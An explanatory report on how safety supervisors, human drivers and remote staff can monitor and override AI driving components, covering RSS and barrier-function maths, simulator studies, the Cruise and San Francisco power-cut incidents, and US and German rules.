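The switch must come before that edge because the car keeps moving while the supervisor measures the distance, makes its decision and applies the brakes. A common method shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of one time step. If the whole reaction takes 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres, so the supervisor must intervene at 35.3 metres at the latest. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before braking, so they must notice the danger by 63.3 metres.

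The supervisor can therefore wait 1.4 seconds, or 28 metres, longer than the driver. This is its main advantage, because the AI component has more time to correct itself. The delay also means the driver cannot back up the supervisor. If the supervisor fails to act at 35.3 metres and the driver starts to react only then, the car hits the obstacle at about 66 km/h.

The recoverable set is harder to compute when other vehicles are moving. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the set of positions that the car, and each vehicle around it, could reach within a short period. If the car's set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set, the safety controller takes over. This is cautious, because an overlap shows only that a collision is possible.

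### A minimum following distance

For the common case of one car following another, a formula gives the switching condition directly. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology. RSS translates common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into mathematics. The minimum distance is

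d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, w the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The other three values are assumptions about behaviour:

- During its response time, the rear car accelerates by at most a.
- After that, it brakes by at least b until it stops.
- The front car brakes by at most B, which is greater than b, and does not drive backwards.

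The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. With w = 0, a = 0 and b = 6 m/s², the formula gives the 35.3 and 63.3 metres of the earlier example. If the rear car may still accelerate at 3 m/s² during its response time, the distances become 36.4 and 83.4 metres. An AI component that accelerates towards an obstacle it hasn't detected therefore adds about 20 metres if a slow-reacting driver overrides it, but only about one metre if a fast-reacting supervisor does.

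When the distance falls below the minimum, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time and must then brake by at least *b* while the distance remains too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car obeying this rule will never hit the one in front, if the assumptions hold. The proof covers the decision but not the sensors, so it doesn't apply to a car that hasn't detected the vehicle ahead.

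The parameter values matter as much as the proof. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.1 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 11.4 metres. As B grows without limit, the gap approaches 36.4 metres, because the rear car must then treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and propose that regulators set the values.

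### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the AI component's command completely. A control barrier function can instead correct the command gradually. It is a function h of the car's state that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. The supervisor requires that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge not at all, so the car cannot leave the safe set. Among all the commands that satisfy this condition, the supervisor chooses the one closest to the AI component's command. If the original command satisfies it, nothing changes.

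For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, let h be the distance d minus the braking distance, so h = d − v²/12. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and an acceleration u changes the speed at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/6. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

u ≤ 6h/v − 6

At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
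| 63.3 m | 30 m | 3 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

If the AI component commands a constant speed, the supervisor waits until the car is 53.3 metres away, then brakes with gradually increasing force. If the AI component is already braking at 4 m/s² when the car is 43.3 metres away, the supervisor does nothing. A real system would also subtract the distance the car covers during the supervisor's reaction time.

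The difficult part is choosing h. If h were simply the distance to the obstacle, dh/dt would be −v however hard the car was braking at that moment, and the supervisor could not use the condition to determine how hard to brake. Including the braking distance in h solves this and also ensures that the supervisor never demands more than 6 m/s² while h is positive. The function then describes the same recoverable set that a Simplex decision module needs. Yang, Islam and colleagues use the closely related barrier certificates to find that set in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*.

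### Tests with learned driving models

Some developers of driverless cars already supervise their learned models this way. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard validation layer that checks every path the driving model proposes and blocks any that breaks a physical limit or a traffic law or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the reason is that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some competitors rely on a single model. But NVIDIA also pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

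Waymo's layer uses AI, which departs from the original Simplex idea. It can probably judge complicated traffic better than a formula can, but engineers can't verify it the way they can verify a braking rule. Waymo's account doesn't include how often the layer intervenes or how often it is wrong, so the published evidence on both questions comes mainly from simulators.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested a small neural network that supervises end-to-end planners, which are learned models that turn sensor data directly into a path. The network uses the planner's internal signals and its predicted positions for other road users to estimate whether the planned path will lead to a collision. In the closed-loop test, the planner UniAD drove 50 times through each of 20 dangerous scenes that a simulator had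 built from real recordings. A high estimate made the car brake at up to 6 m/s² until it stopped.

| Scenario | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 23.7% |

The monitor prevented about 63% of the collisions. It helped least with oncoming vehicles, probably because stopping in front of one often doesn't prevent the crash. A simple rule that checked whether the planned path overlapped another road user's predicted path reduced the average to 33.3%, so much of the benefit did not require a learned monitor.

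Every scene in that test was dangerous, so the test could not show how often the monitor would brake needlessly. Xiong and colleagues measured this on 50 minutes of recordings of ordinary driving, using four planners. They counted an episode as dangerous if the planned path came within a metre of another road user. At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected 34% to 54% of these episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. Even the lower false-alarm rate would mean 30 false alarms an hour, far too many for a car that brakes to a standstill each time. Xiong and colleagues therefore don't claim that the monitor is ready for real roads.

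*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows what happens when a supervisor rejects dangerous paths but has no better path to choose. Researchers from four US universities added a supervisor to SparseDriveV2, another end-to-end planner, and tested it on simulated routes with unusual hazards such as animals on the road. The supervisor scores each path for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and progress. The researchers then added separate detectors to correct the picture of the surroundings, and a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to choose a recovery manoeuvre such as reversing or driving around an obstacle.

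| Version | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully | Interventions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% | none |
| With path checks | 0.095 | 60.0% | not available |
| With corrected surroundings | 0.050 | 74.0% | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% | 20.3 |

The path checks alone removed 79% of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car often stopped and stayed stopped. Recovery manoeuvres let it continue but caused more collisions than stopping alone. With corrected surroundings but no recovery manoeuvres, the supervisor intervened about once every 18 metres. *AutoAgent0* does not separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones, but passengers would be unlikely to accept that rate on an ordinary road.

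The recovery part is also too slow for emergencies. The vision-language model typically took 4.7 seconds to answer, and the simulator paused until it did. A car at 20 m/s travels 94 metres in that time. The path checks took a median of 0.08 seconds, so they could plausibly run in a moving car. The vision-language model could be useful once the car has stopped safely behind an obstacle.

### When the supervisor makes the same mistake

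A supervisor that relies on the AI component's perception of the road may miss whatever that component misses. In Xiong and colleagues' recordings, 10.6% to 20.7% of the dangerous episodes involved an object that the planner had not detected. With false alarms allowed on 10% of the safe samples, the simpler version of their monitor caught a smaller share of these episodes than of the other dangerous episodes, for all four planners. In one simulated crash, the planner did not detect a bus directly ahead and the monitor raised no alarm. Still, the monitor ranked most episodes with undetected objects as riskier than normal driving, so the planner's internal signals must contain some information about objects that it does not report.

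The obvious remedy is to give the supervisor its own sensors and a simpler method of detection. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design that does this with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its detector doesn't identify objects, and only determines whether something is there. Because it uses fixed geometric rules, engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

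y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. The proof also leads to a maximum safe speed. Suppose that k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 0.5 metres high within 40 metres. A car that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from up to 77 km/h. For an obstacle 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed range is 20 metres and the speed limit drops to 54 km/h.

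Such a detector might have helped in Mountain View. A car at 71 mph needs about 87 metres to stop under the same assumptions, and the Tesla covered its last 87 metres in 2.7 seconds. At the start of that stretch, it was already nearly centred in the gore and heading for the barrier. A supervisor using lidar with enough range could have found the barrier in the car's path without detecting lane lines.

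However, a completely separate supervisor that can locate obstacles but not lanes may brake unnecessarily for a car parked beside a bend. Bansal and colleagues therefore let their safety layer use the AI component's lane estimate, which they say safety standards normally prohibit. They argue that the guarantee still holds if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output.

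But two detectors can be independent in this sense and still share a camera, so glare could mislead both. A wrong lane estimate could also place a real obstacle outside the lane, and the supervisor might then ignore it. It seems safer for the supervisor to check the strip of road the car is about to drive over, calculated from its speed and steering angle, and to use the lane estimate only to smooth its interventions.

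### False interventions

Braking for an obstacle that doesn't exist can cause a crash with the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 32 km/h. This one-second gap is too short, but it is common in traffic.

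Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, treats this as a safety problem in its own right. In the worked example, a component that recognises stop signs must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. When there is no sign, it must correctly report none with a probability above 99% per frame. At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate would still produce 18 false detections a minute.

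The usual solution is to act only on detections that persist. However, errors tend to repeat, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. Three errors in a row therefore occur more often than the once every nine hours or so expected if errors in different frames were independent. Waiting can also make the supervisor miss a real hazard. *AutoAgent0* compared its supervisor with one that measured the planner's uncertainty and intervened only after three consecutive warnings. In one test, the warnings did not last long enough and the car hit a pedestrian.

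Gentle braking reduces the harm from a false alarm. With the barrier function described above, a car approaching a supposed obstacle at 20 m/s loses only about 2 m/s in the first second, compared with 6 m/s under full braking at 6 m/s². If the false detection disappears after that second, the driver behind has much less to react to. This works only when the sensors report the obstacle from far enough away, since one first reported at 36 metres still requires hard braking.

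False interventions are acceptable if they do less harm than the collisions the supervisor prevents. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) sets a stricter standard, that a good monitor increases safety without making the system less available. None of the experiments above shows that a supervisor meets this standard in normal traffic. Showing this would take much longer recordings, because 50 minutes of driving is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

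### Safety margins that block normal driving

A supervisor that assumes the worst about every vehicle and road surface may keep a car from driving normally. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines RSS and gives the example of an icy hill, where the safe following distance is very different from that on a flat, dry road. In the earlier example, the minimum gap at 20 m/s was 11.4 metres, but it would be 183 metres if ice limited the rear car's braking to 1 m/s² while the front car still had grip. A car that always kept the longer gap would be useless in traffic, but the guarantee would fail on ice if the manufacturer always assumed a dry road.

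The car could adjust the values to the road surface, but it would then have to estimate the grip, and the proof would be only as reliable as that estimate. The car could reasonably assume poor grip when the temperature is near freezing and relax that assumption once its own braking shows that the grip is better.

A supervisor can also let the AI component revise a rejected command before overriding it. In Bansal and colleagues' design, the safety layer sends back the limits that the command violated and requests a new command. The car carries out the new command if it satisfies those limits. Otherwise, the safety layer applies its own. Either way, the final command is safe, provided that the check is sound and the car started in a recoverable state. But a second attempt takes time. SparseDriveV2 typically needed 0.4 seconds to plan a path on the shared computers used for *AutoAgent0*, so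 at 20 m/s the supervisor would have to intervene 8 metres earlier.

Two studies from November 2026 reduced the number or size of the supervisor's corrections. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) trained driving models further with a barrier-function supervisor in place and penalised them for each correction. This reduced the share of actions the supervisor changed from 13.7% to 6.1%. There were no collisions during the further training in any of 20 runs, and the resulting model also drove safely in simulation without the supervisor.

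*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a supervisor that estimates how much it will have to correct later and may make a small correction early to avoid a large one. Across 100 starting positions in a simple simulation, this halved the total correction compared with an ordinary barrier function. The safety limits stay fixed, so the learned estimate affects only how smoothly the supervisor acts. This seems a sensible use of learning in a supervisor, because a bad estimate makes the drive less comfortable but does not remove the protection.

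*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an architecture that backs up an advanced controller with two baseline controllers. The first still pursues a driving goal, and the second only avoids a collision. Each has its own switching condition with a safety margin, so the car doesn't have to abandon its journey as soon as a problem arises.

### When the driver, the supervisor and the AI disagree

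Suppose a car with driver assistance is travelling at 20 m/s and a stationary van is 40 metres ahead. The AI component has not detected the van and commands a constant speed. The supervisor, using the barrier function above, requires braking at 4 m/s² or more. The driver has seen the van but misjudges the distance and brakes at only 2 m/s². The car can carry out only one of these commands, so it needs an arbitration rule.

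For braking, the car can apply the strongest deceleration requested, here 4 m/s², as with adaptive cruise control. When several vehicles are nearby, RSS similarly limits the car's acceleration with respect to each one and uses the lowest limit, which satisfies all the others. Applying the strongest braking request fails when the supervisor brakes by mistake, so the driver also needs a way to cancel the braking.

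Neither steering direction is always safer. If the driver steers left around a van while the supervisor steers right, averaging the two commands takes the car straight into it, so the arbitration rule must select one command instead of blending them. It must also coordinate steering with braking, because both use the same tyre grip. If the tyres can provide 9 m/s² in total, braking at 6 m/s² leaves √(9² − 6²) = 6.7 m/s² for steering, but braking at 8 m/s² leaves only 4.1 m/s². Moving 1.8 metres sideways then takes 0.93 seconds instead of 0.73, so a supervisor that brakes as hard as it can may cause a collision that the swerve would otherwise have avoided.

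In a reasonable order of priority, the driver's input replaces the AI component's command, and the supervisory system then checks the result. The supervisor can have broad authority over the AI component, because wrongly rejecting a command usually causes only a delay, as long as the car doesn't brake hard in front of traffic. Its authority over the driver should be much narrower, since the driver may have seen something that no sensor detected. The UN rules for emergency braking and Level 3 systems roughly follow this pattern.

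Sha's work suggests an argument for giving the supervisor more authority over people. Sha treats human operators as components that nobody can verify, and gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients request more painkiller but must stay safe however often they press the button. However, a pump can very reliably measure the dose it has delivered, whereas a car must infer from imperfect sensors whether an obstacle exists.

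The arbitration rule must also prevent ordinary driving preferences from overriding a safety correction. *AutoAgent0* compared its own supervisor with an RSS-based one, which could replace the planner's path only if its correction earned a higher overall score. The score included progress along the route as well as safety. When animals crossed the road in one test, the RSS supervisor requested braking, but the planner's path scored higher and the car kept going. The car braked later but still collided. The share of successful routes fell from 63.8% to 55.6% with this arrangement, but because the score could block RSS corrections, the drop is weak evidence against RSS itself. A supervisor should set limits that every path must satisfy, and the score should only decide between paths that meet them.

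Someone also has to take back control after the intervention. If the supervisor stops the car behind the van and immediately returns control to an AI component that still hasn't detected the van, the car will pull away and brake again, perhaps repeatedly. The condition for switching back should therefore be stricter than the condition for intervening. In a car with a driver, the system could also wait for the driver to restart it, as UN Regulation 171 requires after the driver overrides it by braking. In a car without a driver, the supervisor can keep the car stationary, but somebody else may have to decide how it gets moving again.

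## Can someone outside the vehicle override it?

When a driverless car stops and can't find a way to continue, the person who helps it is usually in an office, perhaps in another country. Whether that person can override the car depends on which controls the company has given them.

In remote driving, a person watches video from the car and steers, brakes and accelerates over a mobile network. The commands act on the car at the same points as those of a driver in the seat, but they arrive through a radio receiver. Once the car accepts the connection, these commands take priority over the AI component's, so remote driving is an override.

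In remote assistance, the car sends a query to a person, such as whether a lane is closed, and the person answers it or proposes a path. The person's only means of control is a software input for suggestions, which the automated driving system may reject. Remote assistance is therefore not an override, and it also does not meet ISO/IEC's second condition for controllability, because the system need not carry out the suggestions.

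A remote stop command brings the car to a standstill or keeps it there. It is an override with a single control point.

Most US companies rely on remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks remotely, and that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also ruled out remote driving. These limits protect against careless advice, and an intruder who took over the link could not simply steer a truck into traffic. But they also prevent the remote person from overruling the AI component when it is wrong about what is safe.

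A remote agent may not know about the error. Waymo's reply explains that its agents do not watch the cars and respond only when a car sends a request. Remote assistance, like a transition demand, therefore depends on the car detecting the problem, and a car making the Mountain View error would not send a request.

The car can also fail to reject bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. One case doesn't show how common this is, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

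Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi remotely, as a last resort and at up to 10 mph. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and, according to Tesla's reply, only if the automated driving system grants access. If the system wrongly denied access, the operator could not take over. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a car stuck beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

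### How delay affects remote control

A remote driver sees the road after a short delay, and their commands take time to reach the car. The table shows how a link delay of 0.3 seconds might arise, using illustrative values for each step. It also includes the 1.5-second reaction time used earlier for a driver in the seat. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s.

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
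|---|---|---|
| Camera captures an image | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| Car's computer encodes the video | 0.04 s | 0.6 m |
| Network carries the video | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Remote computer decodes and displays it | 0.04 s | 0.6 m |
| Person reacts | 1.50 s | 20.8 m |
| Network carries the command | 0.06 s | 0.8 m |
| Car checks and applies the command | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| Total | 1.80 s | 25.0 m |

The link accounts for only 4.2 of the 25 metres, but that extra distance can cause a collision. If both drivers brake at 6 m/s², a driver in the seat stops after 36.9 metres and a remote driver after 41.1. Where the first car stops, the remotely driven car is still travelling at √(2 × 6 × 4.17) = 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h, and would hit a pedestrian standing there at that speed.

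Delay affects steering differently. A remote driver corrects for a position the car has already left and doesn't see the effect until later. The natural response is to steer more, which makes the car weave. The Senate office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's speed limit reduces how far the car travels before it responds. With the total delay in the table, that distance is 8 metres at 10 mph and 1.6 metres at 2 mph.

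The companies' own figures come from their letters and from later correspondence with the Senate office:

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas, Nevada | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
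| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms |
| Tesla | Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

Motional's two delays add up to 380 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.3 metres. If Waymo's overseas delay is the same in both directions, the round trip takes 500 milliseconds and the car travels 6.9 metres. Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the network, because its two US sites are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. That is fair within one country, but light in optical fibre needs about 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 km between California and the Philippines, which would explain more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds in the overseas delay.

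The Senate office treats these delays as a serious danger because every millisecond may count in an emergency. That is right for remote driving but seems overstated for remote assistance. Waymo's cars do not rely on remote staff to avoid collisions, and an agent needs a few seconds to look at the scene and think anyway. The more likely danger is that an agent's answer is correct when given but out of date when the car acts on it. The car has to detect that itself, and the school bus case is a reason to doubt that it always will.

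### When the connection drops

A car that loses the connection to its remote driver must be able to reach safety alone. Motional's cars carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if they lose the link while someone is helping them. Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Zoox's can pull over too. Nuro says only that the car will "come to a safe state". If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway.

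The Senate office infers from this that the cars depend on remote help in dangerous situations, while Motional describes stopping as a precaution. Neither description is quite right, because a car may be able to stop without help but still need help to start again. When such a car loses its connection, it blocks the road more often than it crashes, although a blocked road can be dangerous if an ambulance is behind the car.

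### What remote staff could do in the Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors. It had no passengers, and nobody was supervising it continuously. Contractors in Arizona provided remote assistance. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

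| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip caused by the pedestrian's legs makes the car begin to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

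Cruise (2024) published one of these investigations, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. It quotes a Cruise employee's notes of interviews with the remote staff. One said they had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet, and added "You could see and hear the bumps". Another said they had seen that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not question either, because one declined and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) concluded that the investigation had not settled exactly what the team saw. The notes make it very likely that the staff saw the collision and at least part of the movement afterwards, but don't show that anyone realised at the time that the car was dragging her.

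Cruise told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the car had moved on its own and that staff gave remote input only after the final stop. Even a remote stop button would have helped little. If someone had connected at 5 seconds, reacted in 1.5 seconds and sent a command over a link with a 0.3-second delay, the command would have arrived at 6.8 seconds, a second after the car began slowing down.

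A Cruise manager preparing to brief NHTSA planned to say that remote staff had classed the crash as a minor collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. But the car started moving again one twentieth of a second after it stopped, so a person's judgement is very unlikely to have caused the movement.

Koopman argues that the car should have stayed still until remote staff had assessed the scene. It would then have needed their permission to move, and would have stayed put if they didn't respond, so they would not have had to intervene in time to stop it. Waiting blocks a lane, but usually for well under a minute if staff connect in five seconds. Koopman suspects that Cruise chose to move at once because the city had criticised it for stranded cars. After a collision with something that might be a person, briefly blocking a lane is plainly less harmful than moving.

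Waymo told Markey in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from an agent. If a car pulls over without confirmation, the safety of a pedestrian underneath depends on the car detecting that someone is there.

The voice link did work. Firefighters who arrived about eight minutes after the crash used it to ask the remote staff not to move the car. But Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services, though a bystander had.

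### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo's cars caused trouble by waiting for people. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

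Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of the power cut. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go, a check Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. During the power cut so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

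Requests for remote help can outnumber the agents available to answer them. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request takes an agent 20 seconds, 70 agents can answer 210 a minute. Ten cars asking at the same moment would each get an answer immediately. But if 1,000 cars need an answer at every dark junction, each waits nearly five minutes per junction, however fast the network is. The wait would be longer still because not every agent is certified for every kind of request.

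Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman calling this an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the software helped create the demand that the staff couldn't meet. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who clears a car to go achieves nothing if the car in front is still waiting for clearance, so someone has to decide which car moves first.

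Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures. At a city hearing in March 2026 the company apologised and described a triage system for urgent problems, but declined to say when it would have more capacity or how many remote staff it had for each car.

Letting the cars decide more often is reasonable at a dark traffic light, because the situation is familiar and has a known rule, but it would have been wrong in the Cruise crash. Requiring cars to wait for a person suits rare events in which a wrong movement could kill someone. It works badly when the same event affects hundreds of cars at once, unless the company can quickly add staff or relax the requirement for that event.

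### How police and fire crews intervene

A police officer or firefighter at the scene can see what the car is doing without delay, but may have no controls to use. They can signal to the car and hope it recognises the signal, speak to remote staff through the car or by telephone, or get in and drive. Each option either failed somewhere during the power cut or has an obvious limit.

The main problem in San Francisco was reaching Waymo by phone. City officials told the hearing that the company had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. Its emergency line depended on staff who were busy with the same surge of requests, so it slowed down when the city most needed it. First responders moved at least two of the cars themselves. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 responders around the world to deal with its vehicles, but San Francisco officials objected that moving the cars isn't the city's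 job, and Waymo agreed.

Driving the car away requires a steering wheel and pedals. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that US regulators have cleared some models without a wheel and may later allow them to omit the brake pedal. A fire crew could then move such a car only by towing or pushing it, connecting another control device, or asking the company to move it. As more of these cars enter service, a reliable remote connection will matter more.

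Stopping a driverless car is easier, including for people with no authority to do it. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

### Rules in California and Germany

California has addressed several of these problems by law. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a 2024 law, AB 1777, which gives a remote human operator the ability to immobilise a driverless vehicle. This ability is an override, even at companies whose staff otherwise only advise. The law also allows an emergency official to move the vehicle or have it moved, and requires companies to keep a dedicated emergency telephone line.

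Under rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override system, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. When officials declare an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff. The two-minute limit applies only to giving the instruction, so it would not by itself have cleared the junctions in December, where many cars could not continue.

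Companies must now also report every case in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The report must include how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. When the city asked Waymo how long its cars had stood in traffic lanes during the power cut, the company would not say. The DMV can now respond to failures by cutting a company's fleet, hours or area, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis had blocked first responders, and will require licences and emergency response plans.

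Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor can therefore override the vehicle to stop it, but can only assist in getting it moving again. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal-risk condition. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving since December 2025, for a trial period of five years.

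International rules are less developed. GlobalAutoRegs lists remote assistance among the topics that the UN group drafting a regulation on automated driving has postponed. A British proposal for the group's guidance would let manufacturers comply with a police officer's instructions by intervening remotely or by letting the officer drive. A manufacturer that chose remote intervention would need enough staff to answer when many officers call at once.

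## What can defeat an override?

An override helps only if it still works when something else has gone wrong. A driver may see the danger in time and press the brake pedal, but the command may pass through parts that the AI component also uses, and a single fault in one of them can disable both the override and the AI component. Learned components add another problem because developers may use drivers' interventions as training data, so an intervention today can change how the car drives after its next update.

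### From the driver to the wheels

In a car with mechanical steering, the shaft from the steering wheel turns a pinion, which pushes a toothed rack that turns the front wheels. If the power-steering motor loses power, lane centring can no longer steer, but the driver still can, with more effort. Hydraulic brakes work similarly. The pedal pushes a piston that puts brake fluid under pressure, and a booster multiplies the driver's force. Automatic braking usually acts through the booster or a pump in the same hydraulic circuit.

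Steer-by-wire removes the steering shaft. A sensor measures the angle of the steering wheel, a computer calculates the angle for the front wheels, and a motor on the rack turns them. A second motor pushes back on the steering wheel so that the driver feels some resistance. In full brake-by-wire, the pedal likewise only sends a signal. The driver's command is then a number in a computer, like the AI component's, and only the software gives it priority.

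| Part | Mechanical steering and hydraulic brakes | Steer-by-wire and brake-by-wire |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Shared, but the driver can steer and brake without it | Shared, and neither can act without it |
| Sensors | The driver needs none to move the wheels, but the software needs one to recognise an override | Sensors carry the driver's whole command |
| Network | Only the AI component depends on it | Often shared |
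| Computer | Shared for power assistance | Shared for every command |
| Actuator | Motor and booster shared, with a mechanical or hydraulic path for the driver | Shared |

A Ford recall illustrates the first column. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025), a brief dip in voltage could shut down the electronic brake booster while the car was moving. If this happened while a driver assistance system was using the brakes, the system's braking and the driver's power assistance could fail together. Ford recalled 312,120 vehicles and estimated that 1% had the defect. Warning lights came on, an alert sounded, and the brakes still worked, though the pedal travelled further and the car took longer to stop. Suppose a driver can press with 400 N and unboosted brakes give 1 m/s² for every 100 N. The car then slows at 4 m/s² instead of perhaps 8 m/s², and from 20 m/s it needs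 50 metres to stop instead of 25.

Power steering can fail in the same way. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) records nearly 2,200 incidents and one crash in an investigation of steering problems in Tesla's 2023 Model 3 and Model Y. In the affected cars, the steering became heavier, especially at low speed. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, after Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars and changed their software.

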